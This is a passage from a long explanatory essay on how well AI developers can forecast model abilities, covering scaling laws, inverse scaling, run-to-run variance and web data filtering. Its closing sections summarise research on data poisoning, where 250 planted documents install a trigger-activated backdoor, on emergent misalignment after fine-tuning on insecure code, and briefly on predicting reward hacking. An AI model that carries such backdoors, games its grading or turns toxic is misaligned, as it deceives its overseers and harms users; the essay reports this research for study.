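Results also changed between research teams. A second study included ten of the tasks, and three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly states that, in the usual fits, constants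 estimated for one model and one test do not carry over to others.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They also say that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable under current practice, but that better techniques may fix this, as they did for neural networks that were once very hard to train.

The 39 percent depends on which 46 tasks the original team picked and which curves count as simple, so it isn't the share of all abilities that can be forecast. It could understate that share, because a task with a sudden rise might follow an S-shaped curve quite closely, and the BoolQ case shows that a narrow range of models can hide a trend. But all of these curves describe finished models, so forecasts for some of the 18 tasks with simple curves could still be bad.

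### Why wrong answers matter

Some of the difficulty of forecasting comes from how multiple-choice tests work. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from a model's raw predictions to its score.

1. Start with the log-probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could write next.
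2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options listed in the question. This gives the right answer's share.
4. Give the model 1 point if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the right answer. The third brings in the wrong ones, and an invented question with four options shows what can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
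|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 6% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers, combined | 2% | 2% |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 40% | 33% |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the right answer, but it loses the point because the probability of one wrong answer rose even higher. To forecast its score, a developer would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes, and can learn very little about that from average loss over a large body of text.

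The researchers tested this on five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For every question, they measured how closely the models' results correlated with compute. When they measured results by the log-probability of the right answer, about 90 percent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a correlation above 0.75. After the third step, only about 40 percent had a correlation that high, and scoring by points weakened the link further.

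Using the Brier score didn't make performance easier to predict, because the score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. A continuous score can therefore smooth out a jump in performance and still be hard to predict.

These correlations are for single questions, and a score averaged over thousands of questions can be steadier. The same paper notes that the team behind the 46 tasks found clearer trends by averaging across dozens of tests. That fits the weather analogy from Ganguli and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually forecast the wrong answers as well, which would help with multiple-choice tests but not with tasks where a model writes its own answer.

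### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, is especially hard to forecast because the trend may not last. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks that show this pattern. It drew more than eighty entries, and the organisers gave awards to eleven tasks.

In one of the eleven tasks, a model must write a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unpredictably. Continuing a pattern is usually a good way to predict text, so larger models continue patterns more consistently and get this task wrong more often. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, inverse scaling occurs because a wrong answer can be more probable as text than the right one, and larger models choose it with more confidence.

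On other tasks, scores fall as models grow and then recover, which is called U-shaped scaling. An example is Hindsight Neglect, in which the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 95 percent chance of losing $50 and a 5 percent chance of winning $100, and wins. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $42.50 on average. But the model is first given solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so it can easily learn the wrong rule and judge the bet by its outcome.

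Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all eleven tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Scores turned back up on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, kept falling on four, and rose with model size throughout on the other. GPT-4 later did well on Hindsight Neglect too, and OpenAI cited the task as its example of an ability that was hard to predict. Extending the earlier downward trends would have given wrong forecasts for most of the tasks.

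Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models learn to ignore it. They did not test this explanation. They also point out that even when performance recovered, the largest model often scored near chance or no better than the smallest.

Adding one solved example to the prompt was enough to stop the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. A forecast therefore applies only to a particular way of prompting the model, and users may prompt it differently. The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the organisers were looking for examples of it.

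### Forecasting from smaller models

Several newer methods try to improve on the two-step forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a project at Apple, skip loss and predict scores directly from compute. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, their formula is:

−log(score) = A / C^α

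A and α differ between tests. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that random guessing would score zero. If a model scores 50 percent and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises the score to 65 percent, and a hundred times the compute raises it to 76 percent.

The team fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve tests, it was off by about 2 percentage points on average, and its largest error was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. In another comparison, its average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones less accurately. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second.

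This result is compatible with the 39 percent result because the two studies tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple used one training recipe and chose twelve popular tests, while Lourie's team looked at a broader set of tasks and at what happens when the setup changes. Krajewski and colleagues say that their results depend on the data mixture and the recipe. They also used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. When they trained models on C4 alone, performance on code and maths stayed at chance, so there was no improvement to fit a curve to. Their method predicts how quickly a model will improve on a chosen test once it has begun to improve.

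Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes a weaker model start to succeed at that task, and that using more examples makes this work for even weaker models. They measured the loss at which scores began to rise for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

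Researchers used models with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to improve on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began. That margin is wide, since in the same paper a drop of 0.15 corresponds to making the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than four times bigger. On MMLU, the researchers could predict improvement using 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed at the test. The figure was 3.9 for maths word problems, but only 1.9 and 2.3 for the other two tests.

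Snell and colleagues also predicted the model size at which scores would begin to rise on APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of problems. Their estimate was about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because no Llama 2 model of that size existed. They note that their forecasts span a much smaller gap in scale than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast, although OpenAI was predicting an ability that smaller models already had.

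A third method comes closer to that distance. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a test easier by giving models part of the solution, so that even weak models get some answers right. They can show the model the beginning of the solution, show all of it with some words hidden, or combine the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that has the solution. The researchers fit one formula to scores at different amounts of compute and help, and use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

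Researchers used models trained on at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast how a model trained on 10^23 FLOP would do on maths word problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of the model's score of 25.9 percent, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method predicted a score close to 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

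These results are encouraging for a problem that looked close to hopeless. But the main comparison left out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear. The researchers also compared their forecasts with large models that already existed. Only one of the model families came from a set of runs designed to study scaling, so they can't tell how much of the error comes from their method and how much from differences in training.

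The most accurate version also needed repeated training runs. Averaging the results of several runs at each smaller amount of compute gave a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when using one run at each amount.

Both methods need a test chosen in advance. Fine-tuning also needs a set of training examples, and hints need worked solutions or a stronger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that it is getting harder to write tests that have checked solutions and that the best models can't already pass. For long tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this on tests of dangerous abilities.

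### Forecasting from models other people have released

Forecasts can draw on released models as well as a company's own small runs. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 released models on six tests. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models stay below, rather than the typical score. At 10^24 FLOP, their estimate was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard maths problems.

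This is useful because it includes post-training. Pretrained models were already close to the frontier on knowledge tests but well below it on maths and instruction-following. A developer who looked only at pretrained models would therefore underestimate what others could get them to do.

The researchers fitted the frontiers to older models and checked them against models released in the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the frontier was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In maths, too many new models scored above the frontier, because the best achievable score at a given amount of compute kept rising. Instruction-following had some of the same problem in the earliest comparison.

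The stable results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers tested only within the range of compute they had already covered, so they were not forecasting larger models. A flat line that ignored compute also had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training recipe or model design could push scores above the frontier. Their method gives a reasonable estimate of how far ordinary improvements will take models on six known tests, but it can't predict when somebody will find a better recipe.

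### Forecasting after the run has started

Developers can forecast a model's abilities more accurately once training has begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on data from 144 training runs of other models, each with results on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probabilities that model gives to individual tokens, and predicts its scores for the rest of training.

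The network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss, even though those curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The network's uncertainty ranges were also about right, with 77.6 percent of scores falling within ranges meant to hold 80 percent. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6 percent of the time.

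The researchers left 13 of the 66 tasks out of the network's training, and it still predicted results on them better than curves fitted specifically to those tasks. None of these methods comes closer to forecasting an unfamiliar ability. But someone must already have written a test for the ability and measured the new model on it during the first fifth of the training run. The experiments also covered only tasks scored by accuracy, where the model picks from given answers.

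Reinforcement learning looks harder to forecast. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the loss or reward curve. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last known value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves and 0.43 on reward curves from RL. The best conventional curve-fitting method scored 0.62 and 0.13.

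The drop matters because developers now depend on RL for many of their models' most valuable skills. Information about the run did help. In one set of runs, two language models read descriptions of code changes that would take effect later in training, and they correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in those changes. But no method could reliably predict which runs would eventually fail. Zhao and colleagues predicted each run's own training curve, which may not show what else the model is learning to do.

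### Abilities without a test

None of these methods can be used to identify an ability that nobody has thought to test. Each predicts how results will change on a given list of tasks or along a curve that developers already record. Someone using them in 2022 could have forecast a language model's exam results without thinking to ask how well it would predict reoffending.

Researchers have begun to forecast harmful behaviour as well as useful skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, describes a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Given one case where reward hacking later occurs and one where it doesn't, the predictor ranks them correctly 82 percent of the time. However, it uses measurements taken during training, and its designers had to choose reward hacking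 as the target beforehand.

The survey also describes a way to estimate rare outputs. Researchers can send a model a small sample of queries and extrapolate how likely the worst response would be across a much larger set of queries. This could warn a developer about harm too rare to appear in an ordinary test, if the developer knows which harm to measure.

Developers can use loss to predict some of the unknown abilities, though it helps only a little. If models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever their loss is equal, then any ability people discover in one should also be present in the others with that loss. A developer could use years of experience with an old model to anticipate what a cheaper replacement with the same loss can do. But this doesn't work for a model with a lower loss than any before it, and post-training can still change what the old model or its replacement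 does.

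## Do larger models vary more from run to run?

An old model's abilities can be used to predict a new model's only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. But training with a different seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the data, produces a different model. Critics who call large models volatile could mean that the same recipe produces different losses, that it produces different abilities, or that a single trained model gives different answers to the same question. Scale affects each of these differently.

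### Variation in loss

Loss barely depends on the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. The final loss typically differed from the average by about 0.008 (the standard deviation). For comparison, Hoffmann's formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would fall by 0.13 with a hundred times the compute. Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order produced almost as much variation as changing both. Any small disturbance seems to be enough to change how a run develops, but the runs still end at nearly the same loss.

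*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 full pretraining runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Scores were consistent across seeds except in two runs, whose loss suddenly spiked. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, but two failures are too few to show that larger models are more fragile. Statistics of the parameters in these two runs differed from those in the other runs long before their scores dropped. Even so, the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the poor final scores reliably.

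Loss also depends on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before a run, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). In small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues drew these settings at random from very wide ranges, with the highest possible learning rate 10,000 times the lowest. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character (loss measured per character of text instead of per token) of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. Both the extra parameters and the extra data made training less sensitive to the choice of settings.

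A margin of 0.1 bits per character is wide, though. At roughly four characters per token, it equals a difference of about 0.28 in loss per token, twice the improvement Chinchilla would get from a hundred times the compute. The researchers also kept the seeds fixed, so they measured the effect of choices a developer controls, not chance. The result also depends on the model's design. When they moved the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range to the position used in older designs, sensitivity to the settings fell only slightly with size.

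These models are also tiny. GPT-3 had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the 134-million-parameter model, Chinchilla took more than 100,000 times as much compute to train, and the gap is wider for today's largest models. The evidence contradicts the idea that training always becomes more erratic as models grow, but it can't rule out new problems at a scale where nobody has tried hundreds of settings.

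### Same recipe, different abilities

Researchers at Meta repeated pretraining with much larger models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting parameters. These were some of the results at the end of training:

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across runs |
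|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.9 points |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.5 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.8 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.0 points |

The differences are mostly small, and the largest are on tests with few questions, where two or three answers can move the score by a couple of points. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that accuracy can vary by 2 to 4 points between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The two results are roughly compatible, even though the second figure is larger, because the gap between the best and worst of ten runs is usually about three standard deviations.

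All ten models in the MMLU row scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have learned to do the exam at the same point in training. When Madaan's team trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The ten repeated runs stopped at about a quarter of that.

Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in their seed. By the end of training, agreement between the models was around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, two models with the same score could disagree on about 38 percent of questions at that level of agreement. These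 models had at most 410 million parameters, and some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

Larger models in the same set did grow more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed throughout training. Models first became more similar as they learned which words are common, then diverged as they began to use context, although their loss kept improving. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did.

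This convergence was uneven. Models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finished training further apart than they had started. An average over ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how much two models differ on unusual subjects, and some of the abilities that worry people depend on such subjects.

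Luck can also mislead researchers about whether a change to the training recipe helps, especially if they train only one model. Two teams tested a technique in which a model is trained on artificial languages before real text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the technique raised the average score of models with 3 billion parameters by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three random seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that some set-ups reduced the amount of text a model needed in one run and increased it in another.

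The seed may matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same data and settings. Its scores varied about twice as much between runs as they would have from the choice of 1,000 test questions. In Madaan's pretraining runs, the seed generally mattered less than the choice of questions. One fine-tuning project can't show that all post-training varies this much, but it is a reason not to assume that stable pretraining produces a stable finished model.

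### How luck can look like a jump

Small standard deviations on popular tests don't rule out large differences on a skill that a model either learns or doesn't. In the addition experiment from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the seed. At many sizes, the results formed a high cluster and a low cluster.

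As the models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20 percent rose gradually, except at one increase in depth. But the most common score, which a single run is most likely to get, jumped.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model that learns a skill scores 90 percent, a model that fails to learn it scores 10 percent, and larger models have better odds of learning it:

| Model size | Odds of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Standard deviation between runs |
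|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 14% | 17 points |
| Medium | 20% | 26% | 32 points |
| Large | 40% | 42% | 39 points |
| Very large | 60% | 58% | 39 points |

The average score rises steadily with scale, but each model either succeeds or fails, so none gets an average score. A researcher who trains one small model and one very large one has a 57 percent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like an ability appearing suddenly. There is a 38 percent chance that both fail, which would suggest that scale doesn't help, and a 2 percent chance that only the small model succeeds.

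In this example, larger models vary more from run to run until the odds are even. Beyond that they vary less, and if the odds reached 95 percent, the standard deviation would be back to 17 points. So for a skill like this, whether scale increases variation depends on how close the skill is to becoming reliable.

The experiments include cases on both sides of that point. To imitate separate training runs with less computation, the researchers took two sizes of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, and randomly reset their final layers 80 times. They then continued training each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the larger models were more consistent. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance, while those with 0.5 billion split into a group that could produce a valid multiple-choice answer and a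 group that couldn't.

Larger models varied more from run to run on a grammar task. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers followed the correct rule and scored 100 percent, but some followed the wrong one and scored 0, depending on the random seed.

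The training losses of the 80 Qwen copies formed one smooth hump with no clusters, so they showed no obvious sign of the differences between runs. On a counting task, the average score fell as models grew over some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some cases of inverse scaling could have the same cause.

Size still matters. Single-layer models failed at long addition whatever their seed, and the cluster of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly once models were deep enough. But some runs learned the skill at sizes well below those at which most runs did. To forecast a skill like this, a developer would have to predict both the chance that a run learns it and how well a successful model would perform. Most of the evidence comes from tiny models on artificial tasks, and the Qwen copies shared nearly all their pretraining, so nobody knows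 how many abilities of large models depend on the seed in this way.

### One model, many answers

A finished model's answers can also vary from run to run, because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on the same maths tests. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 points. The tests had so few questions that one extra right answer could raise a score by about 3 points.

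Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's mistakes are consistent or scattered, and how this changes as models grow. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. They called variance's share of the total error-incoherence. Their main results use a measure based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with squared errors, which are easier to calculate by hand. For an invented question with four options, asked many times:

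| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, with the rest spread evenly | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 93% |

The team tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, exams, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent, although both were about equally accurate.

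The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

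Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as it falls. If bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 percent even though the model's answers have become more consistent. Total error did fall as the Qwen3 models grew, including on the hardest questions. The study is better evidence about what kind of mistakes remain than about whether larger models vary more from run to run.

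Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusions. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that, on this measure, a nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent and a rock as perfectly coherent. He also argues that most of the experiments found incoherence unchanged or lower in larger models. He thinks they can't support the paper's prediction that failures of very advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A reply on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

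Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended the general approach, writing that simple definitions and measured trends are among the best available predictors of how systems far more capable than today's will behave. That may be true, but the trend with model size on hard questions is not clear enough to extrapolate.

The result about long reasoning is stronger but also open to another explanation. As *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out, a long argument may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions, not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

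Developers can reduce this kind of variation without retraining the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is much less useful when a model acts in the world, because the model often can't undo an action and try again.

### Why nobody repeats the largest runs

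Hägele and colleagues could ask a finished model the same question 30 times because each answer takes little compute, but measuring how much chance in training affected the model requires training it again. Madaan's ten runs together took about a seventh of the compute used to train Chinchilla once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used single runs for its main results because the budget didn't allow more, even though its models were much smaller than Chinchilla.

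A company that can afford a second frontier run has a good reason not to repeat the first one, because spending the same money on a better training recipe will probably give it a stronger model, and only the public would learn much from a repeat.

Even a few repeated training runs wouldn't settle the question. If a recipe produces a dangerous ability one time in four, there is a 75 percent chance that the ability won't appear in a single run, and about a 6 percent chance that it won't appear in any of ten. Testing a finished model can still show whether that model has the ability, but the result may not apply to another model that the same company or a competitor trains with the same recipe.

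Developers could measure part of the variation at lower cost by repeating only post-training. They could start several runs from one pretrained model with different seeds, then compare the results on tests of rare or dangerous abilities as well as on average scores. Like the Qwen experiment, this approach would miss any differences that arise during pretraining.

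## What difference does unconstrained data make?

The critics' third claim is that nobody can say what a model will learn from its training text, because nobody has inspected most of it. Researchers can test this by training models on different text and comparing them. Changing the seed isn't enough, because it can change the order in which a model reads its data but not the data themselves. The term "unconstrained data" needs checking first, though, because developers discard most of the text they collect.

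### How developers filter the web

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They strip menus and advertising from each page, keep the languages they want, and apply rules that remove spam and very repetitive text. They also delete duplicates, and many use a small model to score the quality of the remaining text. *FLUX* (2026), which describes one of these pipelines, notes that others mostly share the same design but differ in details.

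Much of the archive consists of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes using rules to cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, then removing duplicates to leave 9.7 billion, about 4 percent of the original number. *CuraWeb* (2026) found only 41.4 billion distinct documents among 184.9 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed between 5 and 6 percent of those.

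Some developers check training data for more than spam. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, software rated every web document on factual accuracy, coherence, safety and several other qualities.

A program has examined every document and removed most of them, but far too many remain for people to read. A filter also measures only what somebody chose to measure, so a clear, informative page can score well even if nobody would want a model to learn from it.

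Outsiders know even less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Data too large to document

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential criticism of large language models. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the paper disputes the idea that a huge amount of web text must represent everyone. People with poor internet access write less of it, harassment drives others away, and filters remove some of what remains. A model trained on the result may absorb dominant views and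 biases. The data are also too large for anyone to audit thoroughly, and without a record of what they contain, nobody can properly be held accountable for what the model learns from them.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether the problem gets worse as datasets grow by comparing two public collections of pictures and captions from the web, LAION-400M and the much larger LAION-2B-en. They drew 16 million captions at random and ran them through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. They also tested two image-recognition models of the same design, one trained on each collection. Each model labelled 597 standardised photographs of faces, choosing between "human being" and seven offensive alternatives, such as "animal" and "criminal".

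| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-caption pairs | 400 million | 2.32 billion |
| Captions flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| Flagged captions in the whole collection (estimate) | 1.2 million | 8 million |
| Faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The rate of flagged captions was about 15 percent higher in the larger collection than in the smaller one. The paper reports 12 percent, a deliberately conservative figure that compares the top of the likely range for the smaller collection with the bottom of the range for the larger one. A later version of the study, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), also found a higher rate in the larger collection, however strict the cutoff for flagging a caption.

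It is less clear that size caused the increase. LAION's curators kept an image-caption pair only if an automatic score for how well the two matched reached a cutoff, which they lowered from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues suspect they did so to reach a target size. If so, scale lowered the quality, but through a decision the curators could have made differently. The detector is also crude, since a caption containing a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers scored just high enough to count as aggressive.

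The results for faces are more dramatic but less certain. They come from one model per collection, and the researchers say that rewording the labels or choosing a different design could easily reverse them. OpenAI's own model, trained on a different set of 400 million pairs, chose "human being" for only 13.4 percent of the faces, so size can't be the whole explanation. In *DataComp* (2023), models trained on filtered web data with the faces blurred labelled at most 0.1 percent of the faces in any group as non-human. That study used different photographs and labels, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a large web collection doesn't have to produce a model as bad as the one in the table.

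The audit also shows that a very large dataset can still be described. With a sample of about half a percent of LAION-2B-en, Birhane and colleagues could estimate the share of flagged captions to within 0.003 percentage points. But they warn that figures from a smaller dataset may not hold for a larger one, because expanding a dataset can mean drawing on worse parts of the web.

Sampling works well for common content but is nearly useless for rare content. If LAION-2B-en contained 250 captions of some especially harmful kind, we would expect a sample that size to include one or two of them.

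### A few hundred documents can be enough

Rare documents can affect a model because it doesn't need to see something thousands of times to learn it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few documents an attacker needs to plant in the training data to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. Their project included Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

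Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they are trained on so much more of it. To test this, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and three seeds for each set-up, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally.

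A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

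Anyone who knew about the planted documents could have predicted what the model would do. A developer would be surprised only because it didn't know they were there. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since the tests wouldn't include the trigger.

The experiment tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and more complicated ones may take more documents. Its largest model is small by current standards. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

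Nobody knows whether the number stays constant at the scale of today's largest training runs. If it did, 250 documents of the length used in the study would make up about one token in 50 million of JoyAI-LLM Flash's training data.

The clearest way scale could make uninspected data more dangerous is by increasing the number of harmful documents that get past a filter. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of some harmful kind of document. If a developer makes its collection ten times larger and such documents are just as common in the new text, the filter will miss ten times as many. If their effect on the model depends on their number rather than their share of the data, which stays the same, the filter has to keep improving to hold the risk steady.

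### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can surprise researchers even when they know exactly what is in the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on computer code with security flaws. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

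Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. Because the code was insecure in both the harmful and the educational data, a program that searched for security flaws would have flagged both and couldn't have told them apart. The two datasets differed in their setting, and perhaps in what it implied about the character of an assistant who would hand over such code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this kind of explanation, linking the effect to features inside the model that correspond to personas, or characters it can adopt.

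The effect has appeared in several families of models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on four families, including a model with 397 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. After training on insecure code, all four gave answers that a grading model rated as less aligned with how an assistant should behave.

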